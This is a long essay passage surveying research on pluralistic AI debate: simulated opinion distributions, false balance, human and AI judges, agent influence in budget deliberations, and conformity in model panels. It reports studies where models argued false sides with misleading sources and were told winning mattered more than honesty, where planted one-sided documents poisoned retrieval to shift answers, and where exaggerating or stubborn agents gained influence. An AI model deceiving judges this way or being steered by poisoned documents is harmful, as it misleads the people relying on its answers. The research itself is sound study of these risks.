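Surveys are expensive, and most debate questions have never appeared in one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested whether models can estimate the distribution of opinion without seeing any survey answers. For each question and country, their method divides the population by age and gender, adding education, religion or ethnicity where a model judges them relevant. The model then writes several perspectives for each group, because people with the same characteristics often disagree. A model predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and the method averages the predictions.

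The researchers compared the estimates with real survey results for 28,763 combinations of question and country, covering 2,088 questions. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Across four models, the new method's average distance was between 0.27 and 0.29. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities, scored between 0.33 and 0.36. Asking a model directly about a country gave distances between 0.32 and 0.42.

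Despite the improvement, the remaining errors are large. For a question with two options, a distance of 0.27 is at least as large as the gap between an even split and an 80–20 split. An error of that size could easily change which positions are included in the debate. The four models had at most 14 billion parameters and were far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do.

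One cause of the errors is that models tend to put too much probability on a single answer when real opinion is divided, which Wu and colleagues call majority-default collapse. This matters for many questions, because in 56.8% of the combinations, no answer had more than 60% support. In one example, the most popular answer had only 30% support, but direct prompting and Modular Pluralism both concentrated on one option. Their distances from the survey were 0.169 and 0.177, compared with 0.019 for the new method. When a large majority agreed, the new method's predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of the other methods, so it didn't simply spread its estimates more widely everywhere.

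In a distributional debate, this kind of collapse would take time away from minority positions. Suppose a model estimated 90% support for stricter gun laws instead of 61%. The other five positions would share 10% of the debate instead of 39%. If they shrank in proportion, each would fall below a 5% threshold, leaving only one side in the debate.

Surprisingly, the method matched the surveys slightly better when it gave every demographic group the same weight than when it weighted groups by their estimated size. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from the surveys was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with size-based weights. The model's predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so giving those groups more weight also gave more weight to the errors. The result is therefore not an argument for giving small groups extra influence.

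Wu and colleagues also checked whether errors in different groups were cancelling out. They used individual survey responses to calculate how people in 79% of their demographic groups had answered. With several perspectives per group, the average distance on this part of the data was 0.211 for whole countries and 0.267 for the groups within them. With only one perspective per group, the distances were 0.314 and 0.381. Writing several perspectives improved the estimates for both countries and groups, but the model was still less accurate about groups than the country figures suggested.

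### Measured and simulated populations

A simulated population can closely resemble a measured one. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library in which several models take on personas and discuss a task. To create a persona, the system can draw a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and put that person's characteristics and political views into the model's instructions. A large enough sample of these personas has a nationally representative mix of ages, regions and party loyalties.

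But the respondents never answered the new question. The model fills in their answers and may give similar answers for very different people. In three experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues used simulated focus groups to write text for a particular audience, such as conservatives. Real members of that audience preferred the result to a model's ordinary answer in 75% of trials. This is good evidence that the personas help a model write for an audience, but weak evidence that 100 personas would divide on gun control in the same proportions as 100 voters. Ashkinaze and colleagues say they don't intend the system to replace human deliberation.

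The methods differ in how much they ask people and how much they leave to a model.

| Method | What people provided | What the model provided |
|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues' survey | Their views on the question and votes on other people's statements | Some of the statements people voted on |
| Fish and colleagues | Detailed views on the question and ratings of examples | New statements and predicted ratings |
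| Boehmer and colleagues | A short review or comment on the topic | New statements and predicted ratings |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Answers to an earlier political survey | All opinions on the new question |
| Wu and colleagues | Population statistics, such as age and religion | All opinions on the new question |

Only the first three methods start from what people said about the topic, so only they can support a claim about how many people hold a position. Wu and colleagues warn that their estimates shouldn't replace surveys or consultation with the people affected. A simulation can still help draft a list of positions, because people can check and correct the list. An estimated percentage is harder to check, because that requires the survey the simulation was meant to avoid.

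Measured shares have errors too, especially when they come from only a few people, but a survey's sample size lets us calculate how large those errors are likely to be. Simulating 10,000 personas instead of 100 makes the percentages more stable but no closer to what people think, because all the personas share the same model's mistakes. If a debate uses simulated weights, the judge should see them labelled as a model's estimates rather than poll results.

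## What if a widely held position is poorly supported by evidence?

Even a perfect poll measures only how many people hold a belief, and many people can be wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people believed that the drug hydroxychloroquine helped hospital patients recover, although large clinical trials found no benefit. If 30% of a population still believed this, their position would get 30% of the words in a two-sided debate under proportional weights and half under equal weights, regardless of the quality of the evidence.

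Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can count as reasonable because it is popular, even if the evidence for it is weak. They introduce the Overton window for questions with no single established correct answer, so one could argue that it doesn't apply to hydroxychloroquine. But someone has to decide which questions are settled, and popularity affects that decision too. Their definition treats near-universal agreement as enough to make an answer correct which, read literally, includes errors that nearly everyone shares.

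### Separating facts from values

How much a view's popularity should matter depends on the kind of question. Whether surgical masks block more virus than cloth ones is a factual question, and a public survey provides almost no evidence about the answer. How much inconvenience people should accept to protect strangers is a value question that no measurement could settle, so there is a better case for letting the number of people on each side influence the result.

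Most policy questions mix the two. In the gun control example, 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. That position has a factual part and an evaluative part:

- **Factual:** stricter laws would reduce violence by a certain amount.
- **Evaluative:** that reduction is worth the limits on gun owners.

Researchers can test the factual part of a position, and wider support wouldn't make that part more likely to be true. If they found that a particular gun control law had no effect on violence, people who support it only to reduce violence would lose their case. Supporters of gun rights also make factual claims, such as that a gun at home makes a family safer. But some of them think owning a gun is a right whatever its effect on safety, and crime statistics can't refute that belief.

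A designer could therefore hold the debate in two stages. Participants would first examine the factual claims, then take the findings as common ground and debate what to do. They could then reject a false claim without excluding the people who believed it. Facts and values can't always be separated, though. For example, whether "violence" includes suicide is partly a value judgement, and it changes what the researchers measure.

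### False balance and three remedies

Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, which means giving a poorly supported claim the same standing as a well-supported one. They cite a 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff of how leading US newspapers covered climate change. The Boykoffs argued that journalists' habit of giving both sides similar attention had made climate scientists look more divided than they were.

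The simplest remedy is to exclude the poorly supported position. This works well if whoever excludes it is right, but if they are wrong, nobody in the debate can correct the mistake.

Another option is to include the position and state its support beside it, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. On a factual question, the judge needs to know both how many people believe the claim and how strong the evidence is. If the label gives only "30% support", the judge could easily mistake that for a 30% chance that the claim is true.

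The remaining option is to give each position attention in proportion to its evidence. This is circular, because if the designer already knows how strong the evidence is for each side, there may be little left to learn from the debate. A judge who knows that each side's length depends on its evidence could also skip the arguments and pick the longer side, so the verdict would just repeat the designer's opinion. Weighting by evidence makes more sense for a summary that reports what is known than for a debate that tests a claim.

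### What OpenAI tells its models to do

AI companies face the same problem when users ask about contested topics. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) separates factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally give context without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental human rights violations such as slavery, which models should clearly call wrong.

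OpenAI says that when a topic has several perspectives, models should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support," but it gives no formula for cases where acceptance and evidence conflict. Suppose the claim about hydroxychloroquine has 30% of public acceptance and 2% of the evidential support, and its denial has the rest (invented figures). Averaging these percentages gives the claim 16% of the attention, or 480 words out of 3,000. Multiplying them for each side and rescaling the results to total 100% gives it about 0.9%, or 26 words.

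OpenAI's example answer to a mixed question, whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, shows another gap. It includes the claims that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and that they could discourage investment. Both are factual claims that economists study, but the answer treats the whole question as a matter of perspective and doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is for either claim.

OpenAI also tells models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists, but says they should generally agree to argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks. Under these rules, a model could argue for a weak position in a debate, but a model that reports the outcome in its own voice should reflect the evidence.

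These describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI keeps revising them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

### Does equal time for a false claim mislead judges?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions where many people have strong and sometimes mistaken beliefs. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

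The researchers chose judges from 650 people surveyed in the United States, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. In each session, a judge first said whether a claim was true or false, and how confident they were. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy session, one copy of GPT-4o argued for one side, which was the wrong one about half the time. In both formats, the judge then gave a final answer.

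The models could cite both reliable and misleading sources, which the judges couldn't open. For consultancy, the models were told that winning mattered more than complete honesty. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
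| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Giving the false side equal time therefore didn't make judges less accurate on average, and sceptics gained about as much from debate as everyone else. Accuracy after debate differed significantly from accuracy after consultancy for mainstream judges, but not for sceptics. Sceptics also started out about as accurate as mainstream judges, so a person's general views about the pandemic were a poor guide to whether they would judge a specific claim correctly.

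But a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak comparison for someone worried about false balance, who would care more about what happens when judges hear only the true side. Rahman and colleagues report consultancy results separately for correct and incorrect consultants, so we can work this out by pooling the sessions.

| What judges heard | Sessions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true side | 218 | 84% |
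| Both sides, with equal turns | 448 | 70% |
| Only the false side | 230 | 37% |

Judges were about 14 percentage points less accurate when they heard both sides than when they heard only the true side, so equal time does mislead some judges. But it also protects them from the much larger drop in accuracy that comes from hearing only the false side.

This allows a rough estimate of when excluding a side is worthwhile. Suppose a designer removes one side and keeps the true one with probability *q*. The judges' expected accuracy is then 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 0.70 they reach with equal time if *q* is above about 0.70. A careful designer can surely keep the true side more often than that for well-established facts, but this is much less clear for claims that experts still dispute.

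The 70% figure depends on how this experiment was run. All 68 people judged consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. The debate judges had more practice and were probably better at the task, so the benefit of debate may be smaller for ordinary judges. If so, exclusion would be worthwhile at a lower value of *q*.

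Rahman and colleagues also ran the debates with AI judges. GPT-4o got 69.8% right with no persona, and 78.5% when it adopted a human participant's background and beliefs and the debaters knew that persona. A further test on 184 climate claims used only AI judges. Their accuracy fell sharply when a lone consultant argued for the wrong side, but was steadier with debate. However, 146 of the 184 claims were true, so a judge who always answered "true" would have been right about 79% of the time.

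### Judges who start with a false belief

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, in which debate helped people more consistently than it helped AI judges, was also about prior beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each statement fitted a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably accept that the United States only funded exploratory research on them in the 1970s. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights.

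About half the human judges in each condition started with the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged only one debate, so practice couldn't explain the results, though it might explain those of Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

Human accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.028), but it started below chance. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 participants ended up with the right answer, which isn't reliably more than the 46 expected from guessing. The improvement is better evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it leads people to the truth.

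Combining people's answers helped more. When the researchers pooled the answers of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not raise accuracy further.

AI judges were less predictable. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was right 72.3% of the time before reading a debate. Giving the false side equal time reduced its accuracy to 47.5%, about what it would get by guessing. The researchers also instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These models were told to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so some may have been playing the role rather than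 failing to follow the argument.

Panels of AI judges could make matters worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in holding the true general belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, adopting the right answer was more common than giving it up, although with three judges this reversal could be due to chance.

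Neither experiment quite tests a popular but poorly supported position. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, partly because politically polarised questions often have no agreed answer to score against. Their judges' false beliefs about these topics were therefore probably weak. Rahman and colleagues used claims closer to this case, but their sceptics were wrong only slightly more often than other people.

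### Why rebuttal helps, and where it fails

Giving a poorly supported position equal time in a debate doesn't have to make it seem equally credible, because each side can point out the other's errors. If the debater for hydroxychloroquine cites a small early study, the opponent can bring up the larger trials that came later. A newspaper article that quotes two experts, by contrast, leaves the reader to work out which one is right.

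Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is substantial. About 60% of mainstream judges who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one after a lone consultant argued for it, but only about 13% switched when the debater arguing for it faced an opponent. Debaters also presented conflicting evidence in 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants.

Rebuttal works only if someone has a reason to provide it. When two debaters take opposite sides of a factual claim, each always has a reason to rebut the other. In a debate with six positions on gun control, a false claim about crime rates might help three debaters and be irrelevant to the other three, so nobody would challenge it. A designer could add a fact-checker who defends no position and only corrects factual errors. Equal word limits also favour whoever makes the most unsupported claims, because a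 debater can make a false claim in ten words that takes a hundred to refute.

Judges also need a way to tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges couldn't open the sources, so they had to compare two confident accounts of the evidence. Debate made their confidence more accurate, but judges who were more than 80% confident were still right less often than they thought. Letting judges check sources would address this problem directly.

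Even a successful rebuttal may not undo all the effects of hearing a false claim. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) conclude from a review of research that fact-checking improves factual knowledge, especially when it offers a correct alternative explanation. But repeated exposure to a falsehood can still shift attitudes in the direction its author intended. A judge could therefore reach the right verdict on hydroxychloroquine and still become slightly more suspicious of the doctors who refused to prescribe it. Rahman and colleagues asked for a verdict right after the debate, so their results can't rule this out.

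### Balancing the evidence that debaters find

Letting debaters search for documents can also make a debate unbalanced, because the collection they search may be one-sided even if every document in it is accurate. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted documents with true arguments for one side in the collection that four models searched before answering 210 controversial questions with no single accepted answer. When planted documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, all four models' answers shifted towards the planted side.

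They measured the shift by scoring each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it, then averaging the scores over the questions. As a defence, they gave the model a fixed selection of two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document, plus an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average 0.11 to 0.35 points closer to zero, depending on how many documents they had planted and on which side.

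For value questions, a quota like this seems a sensible way to stop one side from flooding the search results. But applying it to hydroxychloroquine would create false balance, because the model would get two documents in favour of the drug and two against, regardless of the trial results. Yang and colleagues' score wouldn't reveal the problem, since the ideal score is an average of zero and correctness isn't measured.

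The experiment also shows that a designer who wants to weight positions by evidence can't just count documents, because anyone can add a hundred articles that repeat the same true point without making the evidence stronger. Someone has to assess how good the studies are and whether they are independent of one another.

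## Do the chosen weights survive the exchange and the judge's verdict?

A quota of documents, words or seats controls only what goes into a debate. The result also depends on who speaks last, who concedes and what kind of answer the judge must give. In the gun control debate, the mixed position could start with a sixth of the words and not appear in the verdict at all, or persuade the judge with only 5%.

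A position's influence is how much including it changes the debate's result. Influence shouldn't always match the assigned weight, because then good arguments would make no difference. A mismatch is a problem when it comes from something unrelated to the arguments' quality, such as speaking order.

### Measuring influence on a budget

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) measured influence in 5,947 simulated deliberations in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In each deliberation, five AI agents interviewed five simulated people (personas) and then spoke for them in a group discussion about how to divide a budget among four priorities. Every agent sent one message per round, so all five personas had the same number of turns. After each round, another model called the Policy Writer drafted a budget, and its last draft was the result.

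Before the discussion, each persona also stated its own ideal budget. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the percentage that the persona gives to priority *i*, and *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the percentage in the group's final budget, then:

Similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *g*<sub>*i*</sub>|

The subtracted term is the total variation distance, in percentage points. The example below uses invented budgets for AI and privacy, one of the study's topics.

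| Priority | Persona | Group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies need consent to use personal data | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Limits on government surveillance | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| AI developers use as little personal data as possible | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| People own their data and receive payment for its use | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The differences add up to 30, and half of that is 15, so the similarity is 85 points. Turning the group's budget into the persona's would mean moving 15% of the money.

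A persona with ordinary preferences will resemble the result even if it had no influence, so similarity alone doesn't measure influence. A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations and only Google's Gemini models as agents, included a baseline. The final budget's similarity to a persona's own budget averaged 74.99 points. For budgets from other groups on the same topic, where the persona had no agent, the average was 68.77, so taking part raised similarity by about 6.2 points.

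Anthis and colleagues randomly varied six features of the agents to see which changed the similarity. The sizes of the effects below come from the Gemini experiment.

| Feature | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Message length | +0.36 for every ten extra words |
| Cooperativeness, on a scale from 1 to 10 | −0.34 for each step up |
| Stating the persona's preferred percentages | +2.45 compared with giving no numbers |
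| Exaggerating those percentages | +2.12 compared with giving no numbers |
| Speaking order | +0.44 for each place later in the round |
| Choice of Gemini model | Up to 1.28 between models |
| Logical argument rather than personal appeal | No significant effect |

These effects are large next to the 6.2 points a persona gained by being represented at all. The personas specified message lengths from 5 to 100 words. If the effect of length is steady across that range, the longest messages gained 3.4 points over the shortest, more than half of the 6.2. The least cooperative agents gained about 3.1 points over the most cooperative.

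The same features had significant effects in the main experiment, which used models from five developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other models, and Mistral Large had less. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 didn't differ significantly from one another. Accurate numbers worked better than exaggerated ones in this experiment, but there was no reliable difference in the Gemini experiment.

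A debate designer can remove some of these effects with a word limit, one model for all debaters and a rotating speaking order. Rotation helps because later speakers had an advantage here, as the second speaker did in Carro and colleagues' debates. The agents' cooperativeness is harder to equalise. Someone with strong views may reasonably want an assertive advocate, but if people learn that stubborn agents win, they will all ask for one.

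The exact sizes may not carry over to other formats. The personas were simulated, and the Policy Writer had instructions to move at least one priority by ten points or more in most revisions, which could have given recent messages extra influence. A judge who must choose between fixed positions might respond to different things.

### Do people find the process fair?

Anthis and colleagues also tested the process on 746 people in the United States, with hypotheses they had registered in advance. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order:

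- **Direct discussion:** the person discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people.
- **Representation:** an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in the discussion.
- **A single AI:** one model interviewed the person, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

When people compared the three at the end, their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for having an agent represent them and 6.1 for the single AI. On a fairness questionnaire, they rated both discussion formats above the single AI, with no significant difference between the two.

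Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 82% of the fairness gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 68% of the satisfaction gap. The 68% matches the questionnaire people filled in after each process. On the final comparison, representation closed only 53% of the gap: (6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1).

A process can feel fair without giving people equal influence. Participants saw their own agent's messages and the final budget, but not how the budget would have changed if their agent had been more stubborn. Some did notice a problem, and one felt their agent "was steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were keener on representation, relative to speaking for themselves, so a designer who adjusts agents to please the people they represent may make the agents more stubborn. 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate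 such a system.

### When the exchange removes the disagreement

The budget discussions gave every persona some share of the result. In other formats, a minority can disappear completely. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of computer code were correct. They first voted alone. Then each model saw the other six verdicts, with short excerpts of the reasoning, and voted again. This continued for three rounds. The models were therefore both debaters and judges.

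On the 291 pieces of code with readable verdicts in every round, the panel was unanimous 39.5% of the time before the exchange, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% by the third. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the verdict changes in the first round, 96.3% were towards the majority the model had been shown.

The exchange also removed dissent that had been a useful warning of errors. Before it, the panel was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the panel was wrong about 22 and unanimous on all of them.

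Persuasion explains little of this. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as in the full exchange. Showing them verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the full rise, and adding the reasons raised unanimity by only another 4.3 percentage points. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found a similar pattern on exam questions, where 55.1% of the answers that changed after a model saw its peers' answers also changed when the model reconsidered alone.

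Shu's main figures describe the easier cases. They exclude more than half of the original 600 pieces, mostly because one model's replies were unreadable, and the excluded pieces were much more contested. Across all 600, the panel was unanimous only 25% of the time before the exchange.

The same collapse may not happen on every opinion question. Code is either correct or not, so several models can converge because they each notice the same error. Shu repeated the main result on mathematics problems, which also have right answers. On the opinion questions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, models switched options in only 7.7% of cases even when their partner had private orders to disagree, compared with 6.4% in ordinary exchanges. But those models mostly agreed with each other already, so there were few minority views to lose.

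Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) provide a closer test in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They took 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose the ones on which commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models then had up to four rounds to agree on who was to blame.

When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they disagreed on 33.9% of the dilemmas at first and 9.4% at the end. Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of the dilemmas and GPT-4.1 in 3.1%. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% of the dilemmas and Gemini in 41.2%. The models had equal turns, but the final verdicts mostly followed GPT-4.1, which was much more likely than the others to say that the person asking had done nothing wrong.

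When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 went from the most stubborn to the most compliant. It agreed immediately in nearly 90% of the dilemmas when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

These are old models, and they had instructions to find the correct verdict and revise their own if necessary. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to prioritise convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts and reached consensus less often. This supports giving debaters fixed sides and leaving the verdict to someone else. If there are several judges, the designer should record their votes before they talk to one another or even look at the debate a second time.

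### What happens when a model has to judge?

An outside judge can still turn an open question into a one-sided result. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this with about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers. They drew on ten datasets:

- **Moral dilemmas:** Scruples Anecdotes, which also comes from Reddit, and the moral stories in a collection called MoCa.
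- **Causes:** MoCa's causal stories, such as whether a father who was late to collect his son caused the boy's injury in a car crash.
- **Ambiguous inferences:** αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of events.
- **Controversies:** questions from the website ProCon, and ConflictingQA, which covers topics with conflicting evidence online.
- **Social norms:** Social Chemistry 101 and NormAd, which covers customs in 75 countries.
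- **Unsolved questions:** Known Unknown Questions, such as whether parallel universes exist.
- **Matters of taste:** questions that a model wrote and the researchers checked, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings.

Five models each played three roles. As an answer generator, the model said whether it agreed, disagreed or found the question debatable. As a judge, it read a short argument for each answer, written by another copy of itself, and either compared the two arguments side by side or scored each separately from 0 to 10. In the debater role, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner.

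In every role, the model could give a neutral result by answering "debatable", declaring a tie or giving equal scores. These options favoured neutrality, because GPT-4o often picked a side in a trial without an explicit neutral option. The table gives the average percentage of neutral results across the ten datasets.

| Model | Answer generator | Judge, side by side | Judge, separate scores | Judge after a debate |
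|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.3% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.4% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |
| All five | 70% | 6% | 39% | 33% |

Side-by-side judging was less neutral than direct answering for every model on every dataset. Judging after a debate was less neutral in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. The four exceptions, where it was more neutral, were Llama 8B on NormAd, Scruples Anecdotes and αNLI, and Llama 70B on αNLI.

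Separate scoring had more exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was much more neutral as a scorer than as an answer generator on several datasets, including αNLI, where its neutrality rate rose from 17% to 82%. But equal scores don't necessarily mean a judge considers the question open. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid more attention to reasoning and presentation than to stance, and often declared a tie when both sides were well argued.

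The paper concludes that debate doesn't preserve neutrality, since average neutrality falls from 70% with direct answers to 33% with debate. But when the same kind of judge compares two short arguments without a debate, the average is only 6%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from asking the judge for a comparison rather than from the exchange, and debate may recover some of it. The prompts differed between the two conditions, so their averages are only roughly comparable.

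Radharapu and colleagues also swapped the debaters while keeping the judge the same. Each judge's rate of neutral verdicts stayed fairly stable whichever models were arguing, and they infer that a judge's stance is probably built in. The rate can't establish this, because a judge could give the same number of neutral verdicts with different debaters and still pick different winners. The inference does fit Carro and colleagues' debates, where the judge usually chose the same side whoever was arguing. If judges often favor one side before the debate begins, changing the debaters' weights may have little effect on the verdict.

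### How far do the judges' answers match people's?

For the datasets that record how people answered, Radharapu and colleagues compared those answers with the judges'. They counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged over several rounds of judging. Always picking the same side gives a 100–0 distribution, and always declaring a tie gives 50–50.

Judges that compared answers side by side were more decisive than judges that scored them separately, and they were also further from people's answers. This gap was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance and is at most 1.

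This result comes partly from the scoring. The researchers mostly kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. If people split 70–30, a judge who always declares a tie has a divergence of 0.03, while one who always picks the majority side has 0.17. A judge can therefore match people fairly well on these questions by always declaring a tie.

In a more recent study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), model judges and three human examiners marked essays from Thailand's bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner gave much lower marks than the other two. The model judges didn't split evenly between these two readings, although they broadly agreed with the examiners on everything else.

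### Do the three roles match the three kinds of pluralism?

Radharapu and colleagues think their answer generators show Overton pluralism because the answers are balanced and varied, their debaters show steerable pluralism because they can argue for either side, and their judges show something like distributional pluralism in the stances they take.

The match is closest for debaters. When judges scored the two sides separately, the winner beat the loser by only 1.13 points out of 10 on average. This suggests that models can argue about equally well for either side, although the judges were copies of the same model.

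It's weaker for answer generators, because a model can output "debatable" without describing any of the reasonable answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' coverage scores are a better test, and they were low.

The comparison doesn't hold for judges. Radharapu and colleagues' examples are fixed tendencies, such as favouring the option that saves more lives, or saying "no" when scientific results are mixed. These tendencies may reflect patterns in the training data, but comparing the judges' answers with people's shows that the judges didn't reproduce the population's split.

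### Which verdict keeps which goal?

The form of the verdict can matter as much as the judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a model judge 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. Scoring the responses separately produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, while comparing them side by side produced ties in 3.9%. Side-by-side comparison was also better at identifying the stronger response. A forced choice is therefore useful when one answer is better, but on a contested question it can create a winner only because the judge had to name one.

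Existing systems in which several models debate are often designed to remove disagreement from the verdict. According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, 20.6% of systems continue until all the models agree, 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments, and 5.2% use a weighted vote.

The gun control debate shows what each kind of verdict does to the three goals. Suppose all six positions have a debater.

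If the judge names **a winner**, such as "stricter laws", a reader who sees only the verdict learns about one position out of six. This defeats the Overton goal, however fair the debate was. It also defeats the distributional goal in any single debate, because a position with 61% support becomes 100% of the result. Over many debates, the winners could match the population if stricter laws won 61% of the time, but a judge with stable preferences won't produce that split. A winner can serve a steerable goal if the user also chooses the judge's perspective, for example by asking which position a rural gun owner would find most convincing.

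A tie that names all six positions keeps the full range of views but implies that they have equal standing. If readers take it as a statement about public support, each position gets a sixth, which is 44 points from the survey by total variation distance. Assigning all the support to stricter laws is only 39 points away, so on this question a tie describes public opinion less accurately than a single winner does.

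A verdict given as a list of percentages can preserve the distributional goal, but only if the numbers come from the population, since numbers the judge produces would describe the judge. It also preserves the Overton goal as long as the 3% for a ban is listed separately and not merged into "other". Percentages alone do little for a steerable debate, because a user who asked for the police perspective wanted to know the reasons behind it.

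A verdict that **records the disagreement** states what each side holds, where the sides conflict and why. It suits the Overton goal, and also the steerable goal if people who hold each view would accept the wording. It doesn't show how common the positions are unless someone adds survey figures.

| Verdict | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Defeated | Preserved only if the user chose the judge's perspective | Defeated in any single debate |
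| Tie | Preserved if it names every position | Mostly defeated, because it gives no reasons | Defeated unless support is equal |
| Distribution | Preserved if small positions stay listed | Mostly defeated, because it gives no reasons | Preserved if the shares come from the population |
| Recorded disagreement | Preserved | Preserved if holders accept the wording | Defeated unless it includes survey shares |

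There is some indirect evidence that recording disagreement helps whoever uses the result next. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, gave debating models access to a shared memory that contained contradictory facts. The memory returned either a single winning fact or the conflicting facts in ranked order. Returning the conflicting facts raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.34 and cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122 items that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. These were factual tasks, so the benefit came from finding the truth rather than from representing people.

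A written record also makes it easy to avoid hard choices. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write rules for governing groups of AI agents. The simulated personas found the rule they most wanted in their group's policy 90% of the time, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Groups can keep adding rules until everyone gets one they want, but a budget has to add up to 100%, so Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets to study real disagreement.

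A recorded disagreement about gun control has the same limit. Legislators can learn from it what each side wants and why, but they still have to vote on the bill.

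## Can one debate serve all three goals?

In principle, a verdict can serve all three goals if it records the disagreement and lists the share of survey respondents who hold each position. But the debate has to include the right positions, models have to argue them well, and the survey responses have to come from people. Existing systems meet some of these requirements, but usually for one goal at a time.

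### Modular Pluralism: one set of models, three modes

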